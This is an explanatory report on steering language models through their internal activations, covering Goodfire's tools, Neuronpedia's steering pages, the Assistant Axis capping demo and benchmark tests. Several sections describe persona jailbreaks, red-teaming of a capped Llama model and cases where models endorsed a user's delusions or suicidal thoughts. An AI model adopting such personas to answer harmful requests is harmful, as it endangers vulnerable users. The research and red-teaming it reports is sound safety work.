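Goodfire was selling a product, and it made large claims for steering. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), its chief executive, Eric Ho, argued that developers are trying to activate a set of features when they write a prompt, and that steering lets them change those features directly. He said that steering should complement careful prompting rather than replace it, and that developers should still use fine-tuning when a model needs new knowledge.

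Prompting and steering are probably less alike than this suggests, given Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that a written instruction acts unevenly across tokens.

Ho's first example was conciseness. He argued that prompts often force a yes-or-no choice, whereas a feature can be set to any strength, and he showed a chart of how average reply length changed with the strength. But a user can prompt the model for two sentences or fifty words. The chart also doesn't show whether the shorter replies still contained what the reader needed, which is the harder part of being concise.

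Ho then imagined a company with ten groups of customers, each wanting a different level of brevity and technical detail. The company could adjust a few features for each customer instead of maintaining ten prompts. End users might have sliders for their own preferences, and a customer service agent could offer bigger discounts when the model detected anger. Ho said these ideas drew on work with customers, but he did not name them or report how any of the systems had performed.

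The preview also had a ready-made example called "Conscious Llama", which combined several features to make the model engage deeply with questions about consciousness. Ho illustrated it with a screenshot of one reply and said the ordinary model did not respond that way. This evidence is about as strong as the screenshots of Golden Gate Claude.

Goodfire tested another proposal, conditional steering, on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. When the system detected an attempt to get around the model's safety training, it turned up a feature for refusing. The company claimed that this made the model drastically more resistant without affecting its performance, speed or cost. Steering only in response to an attack should at least leave ordinary conversations unchanged, as long as the detector rarely mistakes them for attacks.

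### What outsiders built and reported

Outsiders used Goodfire's tools both to read a model's internal activations and to change them. *Apart Hackathon* (2024) describes a classifier built in two days at an event run by Apart, an AI safety research group. The team used feature activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label prompts as adversarial or safe. They reported success but stressed that the work needed further validation. The project didn't steer the model, so it doesn't show whether users could control one.

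The Ember deployment at Rakuten that Goodfire's staff later described was also a detector. It found personal information in users' messages so that Rakuten could avoid passing it on to other companies. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way. It recorded the model's activations on 50 prompts and gave an AI agent a filtered list of the active features to use as clues.

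Others wrote about steering after seeing Goodfire demonstrate it. Strad, a recent graduate who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a talk by Mark Bissell, a Goodfire engineer. Bissell found a feature labelled "discussions of sensitive information" and turned it up, which made the model better at keeping private details to itself. He also showed a method that inserted a prompt advertising Coca-Cola whenever a feature for beverages became strong enough. Strad was enthusiastic but didn't test either method. AI Engineer, which organised a conference where Bissell demonstrated the same kind of confidentiality fix in 2025, was more reserved. In its summary, it described the reliability of ordinary software as an aspiration and said the live demonstration had shown only that a user could inspect a particular failure and change it.

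Strad did try another of Goodfire's public tools, which applied similar ideas to an image generator. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts* describes how users painted concepts onto a canvas, moved them around, and adjusted the features that made up each one, for example to make a boat look less like a sailboat and more like a large ship. Strad combined an ocean wave, tall grass, a pyramid and the fronts of skyscrapers, and published the result. People can judge a picture like this more easily than a chatbot's answer because they don't have to check any facts.

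*Mind the Coherence Gap* reports a week-long outside test from January 2025 that compared Auto Steer with several alternatives, including a simple written instruction, on both of Ember's models. The author chose ten goals, such as being professional or creative, and wrote 30 prompts for each. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, scored the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how strongly they showed the requested behaviour.

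Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, and the written instruction gave the best balance overall. The author also had Llama 3.3 70B choose three features from the top ten search results and set their strengths. On the larger model, this generally beat Auto Steer on both scores, which suggests that Auto Steer's problems came partly from how it chose features and strengths rather than from steering itself.

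In one of the worst replies, the model was steered to be more creative and asked for a story about a magical forest. It wrote "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas" and continued that way. Auto Steer may have chosen a feature that promotes words about creativity instead of one that makes the writing creative, much as the "_primary" feature in Gemma 2 promoted the word "school".

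The author called the results "directional" and warned that the goals were arbitrary and that Goodfire had updated its software since the test. However, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a larger study, *Mind the Performance Gap*. They gave the models exam questions, and the smaller one answered 46% correctly with Auto Steer, against 66% with a written instruction. Other researchers built an interface on Ember for non-specialists and tested it with participants.

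### The end of the demo and the API

By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. The company announced this, without giving a reason, in a one-line notice at the top of its older posts.

Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, discussed the first API that same month on the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She said that the company had tried steering with it and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". Goodfire had previously said that steering could be significantly more powerful than those techniques. Deng did not give this shortfall as the reason for withdrawing the API, and the two may be unconnected. She said that Goodfire was rethinking its approach to improve steering, and that two of its researchers were experts in it.

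In the same episode, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, while it searched a large codebase for a bug. He strengthened a feature for Gen Z slang, and after a short delay the model began to use slang in both its reasoning and its replies. It could still use its tools. Bissell called the demo "pretty hacky", and nobody measured whether the slang affected the bug search. Deng later said that Goodfire wanted steering to be useful for more than changes of style, and that something like legal reasoning would need much more sophisticated interventions.

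Outsiders can still repeat some of the work on Ember, which was not possible with Golden Gate Claude. Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), and Meta's models are available to download. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced initial support for the larger SAE, so people could look up its features without running the model themselves.

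Since then, Goodfire has worked on using knowledge of a model's internals to guide its training. SVDaily reported that one such method had halved a model's hallucinations. The company has also worked on extracting discoveries from scientific models, such as possible biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Later in 2026, its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that most individual neurons in large language models have one main job that people can understand. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this claim was important but overhyped.

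## Neuronpedia's public steering page

Neuronpedia's steering page gives visitors much the same controls as Goodfire's preview did, and it is still open. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023. It began as a game in which players explained what individual neurons respond to. Decode Research now runs it, and its supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

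Steering is one of many tools on the site. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a public database of data from inside models, plus free tools that need no setup or GPU. When a research group publishes a set of SAEs, Neuronpedia puts them online, gives each feature its own page and lets visitors search the labels. By November 2026 the search covered 50 million features and vectors. These are spread over dozens of models, and a feature found in one model does not apply to another.

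### Steering step by step

The quickest way to steer a model is to choose a preset, a ready-made selection of features that often comes with a saved example conversation. A visitor who has seen a feature named in a paper or forum post can enter its source and number instead of searching the labels. Each feature has a strength slider, and a separate setting multiplies all the strengths.

Visitors with an account can also upload their own steering vector by supplying its list of numbers, the model, the layer and a default strength. In Neuronpedia's example, the vector's label is "dinosaurs", the model is the chat version of Gemma 2 2B (a small Google model with about two billion parameters), the default strength is 44, and the message is a request for a one-sentence story. Each uploaded vector gets a page like any feature's.

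The advanced settings affect how to interpret the replies. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference between the steered and unsteered replies comes from the steering and not from chance. At higher temperatures, a visitor can change the random seed to see whether the effect persists. The presence penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This can hide the fact that the steering strength is too high, because endless repetition is one of the clearest signs of that.

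Another checkbox controls whether steering applies to special tokens. If Goodfire was right about how much these tokens matter, the setting could make a large difference to a chat, but a newcomer has little reason to change it.

The Share button saves the chat and creates a link to it. These links are better evidence than most of the Golden Gate Claude screenshots because they preserve the conversation instead of a single reply.

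### What the strength number means

The meaning of the slider's number depends partly on which of Neuronpedia's three steering methods is used. For a steering vector v of length one, the dot product x · v measures how far the activation x already points along v.

Simple addition, the default, is the familiar rule x' = x + αv. The second method, orthogonal decomposition, leaves alone everything in x that does not lie along v, and multiplies the part that does:

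x' = x − (x · v)v + α(x · v)v

The third, the projection cap, only acts when the activation goes too far along v:

x' = x − max(0, x · v − α)v

The Assistant Axis demo uses this last method.

In the worked example, the toy activation x = (2, 1, 0) and the vector v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) give x · v = 0.6. At a strength of 8, addition raises that value to 8.6, decomposition raises it to 4.8, and the cap leaves it at 0.6 because it is already below the limit. At a strength of 0, addition does nothing, while decomposition and the cap both lower the value to 0. A strength of 1 has no effect under decomposition.

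Decomposition multiplies the component of a token's activation that lies along the steering vector, so it has no effect when that component is zero. Addition would probably work better for making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a pretzel recipe.

Strengths also differ between features under the same method, so a visitor can't assume that a strength that works for one feature will work for another. One uploaded vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with a label about strings, numbers and temperatures in programming, has a default strength of 55.75 on its Neuronpedia (2025) page. The site's sample code steers a feature at 38.5 with a multiplier of 4, for a total strength of 154. miLLM's *Feature Steering*, the guide to a separate tool that uses the same scale, advises starting between 5 and 20 and warns that values above 100 or below -100 frequently make the output repetitive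 or incoherent. Both Neuronpedia's example and this warning may be right, because the guide adds that the workable range depends on the SAE and the layer.

### Which models visitors can steer

Neuronpedia's home page lists more than 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek V4 Flash, but visitors can steer only those with "inference enabled", meaning the site runs the model. The Available Resources page has the current list, which changes.

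Neuronpedia's steering page added Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models in Goodfire's Ember, on 22 November 2025, with Goodfire's SAE. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was already available, and Neuronpedia planned to add steering for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b that month. The page's instructions also use both versions of Gemma 2 2B. The base version continues a text instead of answering a question, so a newcomer who gets a strange reply may blame the steering for behaviour that the unsteered model also shows.

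Visitors to Neuronpedia can browse the features of some models but can't steer with them. The site has an SAE for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model behind Goodfire's original preview, but in 2025 its *Llama3-8B-IT* page had inference switched off and a button for requesting it.

### The Gemma Scope demos

Many people probably came across the steering tool through a demo that Neuronpedia built with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, published on 31 July 2024, linked to the demo and announced more than 400 SAEs for two small Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features. The SAEs cover every layer and sublayer of these models. This helps researchers follow a concept through a model, but people who only want to steer have to choose among many features with similar labels. DeepMind noted that many of the features probably overlap.

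The demo is designed for people with no background in the subject. Google DeepMind opens it by explaining that the inner workings of AI models are a mystery because people grow the models rather than design them. Tips, caveats and technical details are optional, and a separate link leads to the advanced steering page. The only model is Gemma 2 2B, so a beginner doesn't have to choose one.

In October 2025, Hussein and colleagues put the demo at the end of their explainer on SAEs, after a diagram of a "cats" feature, and invited readers to try several features and see what changing the strength does. This is sensible advice because most problems come from the strength setting. Their explainer also includes a map of one Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features. Many of these concern programming, so someone looking for a tone of voice may find fewer options than the total suggests.

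Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demo has a narrower purpose than the 2024 demo. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models, in December and hoped that researchers would use it against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. The new demo concentrates on safety-related features in Gemma 3 27B, the largest of these models, and refers beginners to the 2024 demo. Its three sections cover safety features, tracing a model's reasoning steps, and feature pages that visitors can search and test. Google's *Gemma Scope* page advertises a tutorial for modifying the model's behaviour, but steering is no longer the obvious next step for a beginner.

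The labels also arrived late. The demo page first listed 26 January 2026 as their due date, and Neuronpedia later moved it to 14 February for some models. In the meantime, a search could fail because the feature had no label yet.

### What people did with it

*Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside*, a blog post by liamobuilds dated 2 April 2026, is the most detailed recent account of an amateur steering a small model. The blogger tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma, steering at layer 13 of 26 with an SAE from Google. The post doesn't mention Neuronpedia, which hosts a Gemma model of that size, so the blogger may have used their own code. It also doesn't give the steering strengths, which makes the failures hard to diagnose.

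A science-fiction feature made the model talk like a character in a game. When asked what love is, it addressed the user as one of a group of hunters and called love "fluid, versatile and frequently dangerous". When the blogger typed that an alien was killing them, the reply began "You'sssuallyyyy the ones who messed up", which suggests the steering was already damaging the model's spelling and grammar.

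The cooking feature worked better. The model described love as "a culinary mystery" with no single recipe, then cited a Food Network article that does not exist. When asked how to make AI safe, it compared the task to a stack of layers and recommended a lot of garlic.

liamobuilds thought a question about where to live was the most important result. The ordinary model preferred Italy to South Africa because of its history, landscapes and culture, while the cooking model chose South Africa for its food. So the steering appears to have changed the decision as well as the vocabulary, and nothing in the reply told the user that someone had interfered. That would be a serious problem if it happened reliably. But the article shows one reply from each version, and a model that picks its words at random may choose differently on the next run.

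Two attempts failed. A San Francisco feature had almost no effect, which the blogger attributed to the concept being too broad for a single feature. A steering strength that was too low could also explain this, as could a feature whose label described its inputs but not its effect. The blogger also couldn't find a Golden Gate Bridge feature and thought the model was too small to have one. That may be right, although Gemma 2 2B, which is only about twice as large, has a feature that Neuronpedia labels as references to "Golden" and "Gate". A visitor would have to turn it up to see whether it produces text about the bridge or just the two words.

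Researchers mostly use the site to find features and then steer them elsewhere. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later imitation of Golden Gate Claude, used Neuronpedia's labels to find Eiffel Tower features in layers 3 to 27 of a Llama model. The tutorial *easily evaluate sae steered models with eleutherai* shows how to run standard tests on a steered model, using software from the research group EleutherAI. Its example is a dog feature found on Neuronpedia, number 12082 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

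The site's team adapted the steering interface into a prototype for red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking a model into bad behaviour to find its weaknesses. Neuronpedia said this took only a few tweaks but did not describe the results.

Students use the site too. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a Northeastern University group that studies the internals of neural networks, include a part on using Neuronpedia, followed by one on steering. Bau Lab's *Week 0* describes interdisciplinary teams of about three students who study how language models represent concepts from outside computer science and aim to write publishable papers. These students get weeks of teaching on steering and on how to validate a result, so their experience, if anyone recorded it, would be a poor guide to an ordinary visitor's.

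### One feature, two labels

Visitors to Neuronpedia usually choose a feature by its label, but the labels have not always been reliable. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, which introduced the site to researchers in 2024, described its automatic explanations as "not currently amazing". Neuronpedia has since redone many of the Gemma Scope labels with newer models.

Search results can still be confusing. Feature 17058 at layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B has two labels on its Neuronpedia page. The first, written by an OpenAI model, describes references to the term "cat" in software such as Tomcat, a program for running websites. The second, written by a Google model, is "cat within words". The labels differ slightly, and neither is about pets. Someone who found this feature by searching for "cat" and wanted a chatbot that loves cats would probably be disappointed.

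Better wording can only help so much, because a feature's label reflects its SAE encoder weights, wᵢ, while steering adds its decoder direction, dᵢ. Training links the two, since dᵢ has to help rebuild the activations of the texts that wᵢ picks out, but it doesn't make them the same. The layers after the steered one also respond to dᵢ in ways that can't be learned from any list of activating texts.

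This complaint would still apply if a label fitted every text that activates the feature, weakly or strongly, unlike the complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge label.

According to the EleutherAI tutorial, its example feature refers to dogs and has a highest recorded activation of 125.39. The writer set the strength to 240, a little under twice that, and noted that people had found on Neuronpedia that the feature makes the model talk about "dogs and obedience". Perhaps much of the model's training text about dogs is about training them, or perhaps the feature's direction overlaps with one for obedience. Either way, the label mentions only dogs. This hardly matters for a joke, but a pet-food company that wanted friendly mentions of dogs would also get unwanted talk of obedience.

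Neuronpedia does give visitors ways to check a feature's effect. The feature's page lists the tokens whose scores it raises most, which roughly predict its effect, and has a Steer button beside the box for testing whether a text activates the feature. Users can also add their own explanations, so someone who discovers the obedience problem could record it for others.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three small models to test whether features that are easier to interpret also steer better. They found some correlation, so a clear label is some evidence that a feature will steer well, but users still need to test it.

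### What the site keeps

Neuronpedia stores visitors' steering results, mainly to save time. According to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site can show a stored result again immediately, while recomputing it would take about ten seconds, or much longer on a busy day. The site therefore probably has something close to a usage log, at least for the sessions it has stored, but other people can see a result only if the visitor shares the link.

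Neuronpedia's public exports don't appear to include steering sessions. The privacy policy allows exports of data that users contribute, and gives explanations of neurons as the example. The *API and Exports* page offers complete downloads for some SAEs and mentions features, explanations and activations. Neither mentions steering sessions, and releasing them would seem to conflict with Neuronpedia's promise that nobody else can browse them.

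There also seems to be no published count of how many people have steered a model on the site, or analysis of what they tried. Neuronpedia's hosting provider supplies anonymous visitor figures, but the team has not published them alongside the steering tool. The nearest public figures are for the code and don't measure use of the tool. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 794 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 98 copies made by other developers.

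Even a complete log from the site would miss some steering, because anyone can download the code and run a private copy, and researchers often take a feature's number from Neuronpedia and steer on their own machines.

Neuronpedia's steering service makes the site hard to study from outside, but it would make a small experiment easy to run. Programmers can send it up to 240 steering requests an hour, and each returns an ordinary reply and a steered one. In an hour, a researcher could test one feature at eight strengths on 30 questions. The researcher would still have to add a prompting baseline and a scoring rule.

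## The Assistant Axis demo, January 2026

The Assistant Axis demo uses steering to try to stop Llama 3.3 70B from slipping out of its usual character as a helpful AI assistant. Golden Gate Claude and most experiments on Neuronpedia's steering page instead gave a model a new interest or manner. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which the team did through an Anthropic fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

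### How the researchers found the axis

A language model trained on much of the internet can write in almost anyone's voice. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to speak as one character, the assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model is acting as the assistant at a given moment, and called it the Assistant Axis.

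They began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and had Claude write five system prompts for each. The model then answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model discarded replies that didn't take on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector per role. They repeated this for the model's ordinary self, using neutral system prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or none at all. The axis is a subtraction:

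v = (average activation as the ordinary assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

The researchers computed this direction at every layer of three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method needs no SAE, so the demo avoids misleading feature labels, but the direction could still contain other differences between the two groups of replies.

A second analysis makes that less worrying. Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the role vectors alone to find the direction along which they differ most. In all three models, that direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to roles like reviewers and consultants, with the ordinary assistant almost at the consultant end. It also pointed roughly the same way as the axis from the subtraction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 means the same direction and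 0 means a right angle).

Steering along the axis also had the expected effect. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. When they steered Llama and Gemma further, both began writing mystical, theatrical prose.

### A floor instead of a constant push

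Anthropic explained that constantly steering a model towards the assistant could reduce harmful replies but might also damage its abilities. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too low on the axis. In the notation used earlier, with v scaled to length one, the rule is

x' = x − min(x · v − τ, 0)v

Here τ is a fixed threshold. If x · v is above τ, the minimum is zero and x stays the same. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. The word "cap" is a little confusing, because τ is a floor. Neuronpedia's projection cap sets a ceiling, but the two rules are equivalent if v points the other way, since limiting role-play in this way is the same as setting a minimum for acting as the assistant.

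Take the toy activation x = (2, 1, 0) again, and let the axis be v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with τ = 2. Then x · v = 0.6, which is 1.4 below the floor. The rule adds 1.4v = (0, 0.84, 1.12) and gives

x' = (2, 1.84, 1.12),

whose value along v is exactly 2. On another token, where the value is already 5, the rule does nothing. Adding 1.4v to every token would have raised that 5 to 6.4, and clamping at 2 would have pulled it down to 2.

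The bridge feature was steered much more strongly. In its paper, Anthropic clamped the feature to ten times its highest recorded value. If that value were 6, both tokens would go to 60, whatever the conversation was about. Capping leaves one token alone and moves the other to a value the model often reaches without steering.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get useful effects. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. After trying several values of τ, they chose the 25th percentile across a large set of replies in which the models spoke both as themselves and as other characters. They noted that the average ordinary assistant reply falls at about this value.

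That choice is in tension with Anthropic's statement that capping leaves most behaviour untouched. If the floor is near the average for ordinary replies, many of those replies, perhaps close to half, should fall below it. Capping would then also change many harmless replies, though probably only slightly.

### When models drift

To see when a model leaves its usual character, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophy about AI. For each of these four subjects, they ran 100 conversations with each target model and each simulated user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

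The models stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations and mostly did in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. All three models moved well away from the assistant end in therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user. Messages associated with low positions on the axis included emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

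A model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Conversations therefore seem to drift largely because the user's messages do, so the term "drift", which suggests a gradual loss of stability, only partly fits the measurements. This also means that a model can return to the assistant range. In one example, Qwen began by playing a character who dealt in insider trading. After enough ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back to that range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

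The simulated users are a weakness of the study because people in distress may write quite differently. Their instructions said they were there "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior", and told them to write at most two sentences and not to be polite. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the conversations were probably not fully realistic and suggested repeating the study with human participants.

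The researchers also tested whether position on the axis matters for safety. They put a model into one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation (the squared correlations). Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the assistant end, but the character mattered too. The demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the assistant.

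### What capping prevented and what it cost

The main test of capping used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Each asked the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked without a jailbreak. A language model judged the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

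With the best settings, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, the two models for which the researchers reported capping results. Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Even with a 60% reduction, a jailbreak that works 65% to 88% of the time would still work about 26% to 35% of the time.

The researchers used four standard tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, to check whether steering harmed the model's other abilities. They reported no loss of performance, and some settings slightly improved some scores. This is encouraging because many attempts at steering do damage those abilities.

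Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and appear to have picked the best using the same tests on which they reported success, which tends to make the chosen combination look better than it is. They also chose settings by adding up the changes across the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. In a related experiment, switching to faster software lowered scores by 2% to 3%, so a small drop caused by capping would be hard to detect.

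None of the four tests covers creative writing or role-play, where capping seems most likely to interfere. A novelist who wants a convincing villain is asking the model to move away from the assistant persona. Qwen would still take on a role under capping, but the researchers did not measure how well it played one. They also compared capping only with the unmodified model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit could have been achieved by a written instruction to remain an assistant.

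In the paper's case studies, the researchers replayed the user messages from conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or deepened a distressed user's isolation, this time with capping. The capped models responded more cautiously and suggested contact with other people. In one conversation, the uncapped Llama endorsed a user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised them as signs of serious distress. A real user would probably have answered the capped model differently, though, so a replay can't show how the conversation would have gone.

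### Two models side by side

The demo was open by 20 January 2026, when one tester took screenshots of it, and its host still listed it in August. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) page shows two chats with Llama 3.3 70B, one ordinary and one capped. Between them, a gauge running from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" shows where each model is on the axis. Visitors can open a prepared conversation ("Isolation", "Sycophancy" or "Tax Fraud") or write their own messages in "Free Chat". Anthropic warns that some of the material refers to self-harm and that vulnerable people should not view it.

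Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced the demo in the newsletter *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, where they invited visitors to red-team the capped model with their own chats and share the results. They said the model could be broken and wondered how easily people could do it. This gave visitors a clearer task than Golden Gate Claude had, since they could look for particular failures.

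The demo also improves on Golden Gate Claude by putting the ordinary model on the same page, as Neuronpedia's steering page does. A visitor who gets a strange reply from the capped model can see at once whether the ordinary one did the same. The gauge shows whether the model's internal position changed along with its words, which a transcript can't show.

The demo is still a weak experiment. The page labels the two models, and the capped chat opens with a greeting that describes the model as "better at maintaining 'assistant-like' behavior." Visitors who expect the capped model to be better may well read its replies more kindly. Hiding the labels and randomly swapping the two sides would fix this, and asking visitors which reply they preferred would produce data.

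The researchers also picked the prepared conversations, which presumably show capping at its best. In a free chat, the two conversations diverge after the first reply, so a later message may fit one model's answer better than the other's. Neuronpedia does not appear to have published results from visitors' sessions, such as how often the capped model gave a harmful reply when the ordinary one did not.

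### What outsiders found

The only detailed outside test of the demo seems to be *The Assistant Vector*, by a pseudonymous jailbreaker, Spiritual Spell (2026). When the tester tried to provoke harmful replies, sometimes both models complied, sometimes both refused, and sometimes only one complied. The tester was most struck by repeated cases in which the capped model complied and the ordinary one refused, and argued that the axis measures willingness to help rather than safety.

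The evidence is thin. The post doesn't give the number of trials, and the tester acknowledged that the demo's replies varied between runs. In the main example, the post describes the ordinary model as much further from the assistant end, at about −1.5, but its table gives that score for the first message. By the third message, where the models' behaviour differed, their scores were nearly the same, at about −0.73 and −0.7. The example therefore can't show that being closer to the assistant end caused the harmful reply.

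Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks that ask a model to become someone else, so their figures don't cover attacks that appeal to the assistant's helpfulness. They also found that steering towards the assistant mostly made models redirect harmful requests. It increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. Capping may do little against a user who never asks the model to change character. Testing this would mean running a fixed set of such attacks many times, with and without capping.

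Spiritual Spell also reported that the demo's system prompt limits replies to three sentences. If so, visitors see shorter replies from both models than they would in ordinary use.

The AI HEART Project, a group that also writes about gradual drift in chatbots, raised another objection in its commentary *The Assistant Axis*. It found the paper interesting but argued that it neglects the interaction between the model and its user. The finding about users' latest messages gives this some support. If the conversation moves the model, changing the conversation might help in addition to capping.

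*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for very long coding sessions, found that models drifted over thousands of steps, although coding had kept them steady in Lu and colleagues' 15-turn conversations. It also found that steering Qwen 3 32B along the axis restored its position but did not improve a judge's scores for its behaviour. When the demo's gauge returns to "Assistant", the reply may therefore not have improved, and visitors still need to read it to find out.

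## Measured tests of the steering used in the demos

Visitors to the demos mostly judged steering by reading a few replies. Researchers have also scored steered models on hundreds or thousands of questions, usually with another language model as the judge. In several of these tests, they also gave the unsteered model a written instruction to produce the same behavior, a comparison the demos left out.

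### Anthropic's experiments on social bias

In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude closed, Anthropic steered the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with features from the same 34-million-feature SAE. It chose 29 features related to social bias or political views, such as "Gender bias awareness" and "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance", and tested each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. It used two exams, one on general knowledge (MMLU) and one on medical research (PubMedQA), to check whether the model kept its abilities. It used two other sets of questions to measure nine kinds of social bias and the model's choices on abortion and immigration.

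Exam scores held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply beyond that. The same "sweet spot" applied to all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The earlier paper had set the bridge feature at ten times its recorded maximum. If the two studies used the same scale, that setting was well outside this range. If the public demo used a similar strength, this would fit the invented facts that its visitors reported.

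Steering a feature between −5 and 5 often had the effect its label suggested. Moving the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the same change to a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced those answers by 47%.

Steering also had effects that the feature labels did not suggest. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic thought the steered model might be overemphasising gender in a way the test counted as bias. It also pointed out that a feature labelled as being about discrimination could push the model either towards discrimination or away from it.

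Two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple Perspectives", did better. They tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias within the sweet spot, although the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on the bias questions. At a strength of 5, "Multiple Perspectives" cut the total bias score by only about 3%, with larger cuts for age (17%) and disability (7%).

Anthropic concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes". It tested 29 features out of millions, using multiple-choice questions with only ten samples per question. It also steered the model while the model processed the user's question, which may have had additional effects.

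In a small side experiment, the researchers used prompts instead of steering to shift the model's answers on abortion and immigration. The prompts were about as effective and as specific as steering. The off-target effects may therefore come partly from the model itself, which seems to link these opinions whichever method is used to change them. Anthropic called this comparison limited, and it covered only two topics.

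### AxBench

Anthropic tested features it had picked for a purpose, whereas a visitor to Neuronpedia searches the labels for a concept and hopes the feature works. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to the visitor's method. They drew lists of 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope SAEs and steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each.

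For each concept, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions from a public test set. A good reply had to carry out the instruction and include the concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, used half the instructions to find the best one, and scored the model on the other half. This tuning gave the features a better chance than they would get from a visitor adjusting a slider by hand.

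A language model judged each reply, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, S is zero. For example, a fluent, helpful reply that never mentions the concept gets 2 for fluency, 2 for the instruction and 0 for the concept. Its S is 0, while an ordinary average would be 1.33. A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 has an S of 1.5.

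This comes fairly close to measuring control in the sense used here, because a reply that ignores the question can't make up for it by mentioning the concept a lot. The main gap is accuracy, since the judge assessed whether a reply was related to the instruction. A reply like the one from Goodfire's pirate, which gave the wrong size for the Andromeda Galaxy, could still score well.

The table gives the main results, with the two layers averaged for each model.

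| Method | How it works | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one steering vector from labelled examples | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
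| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the labelled feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

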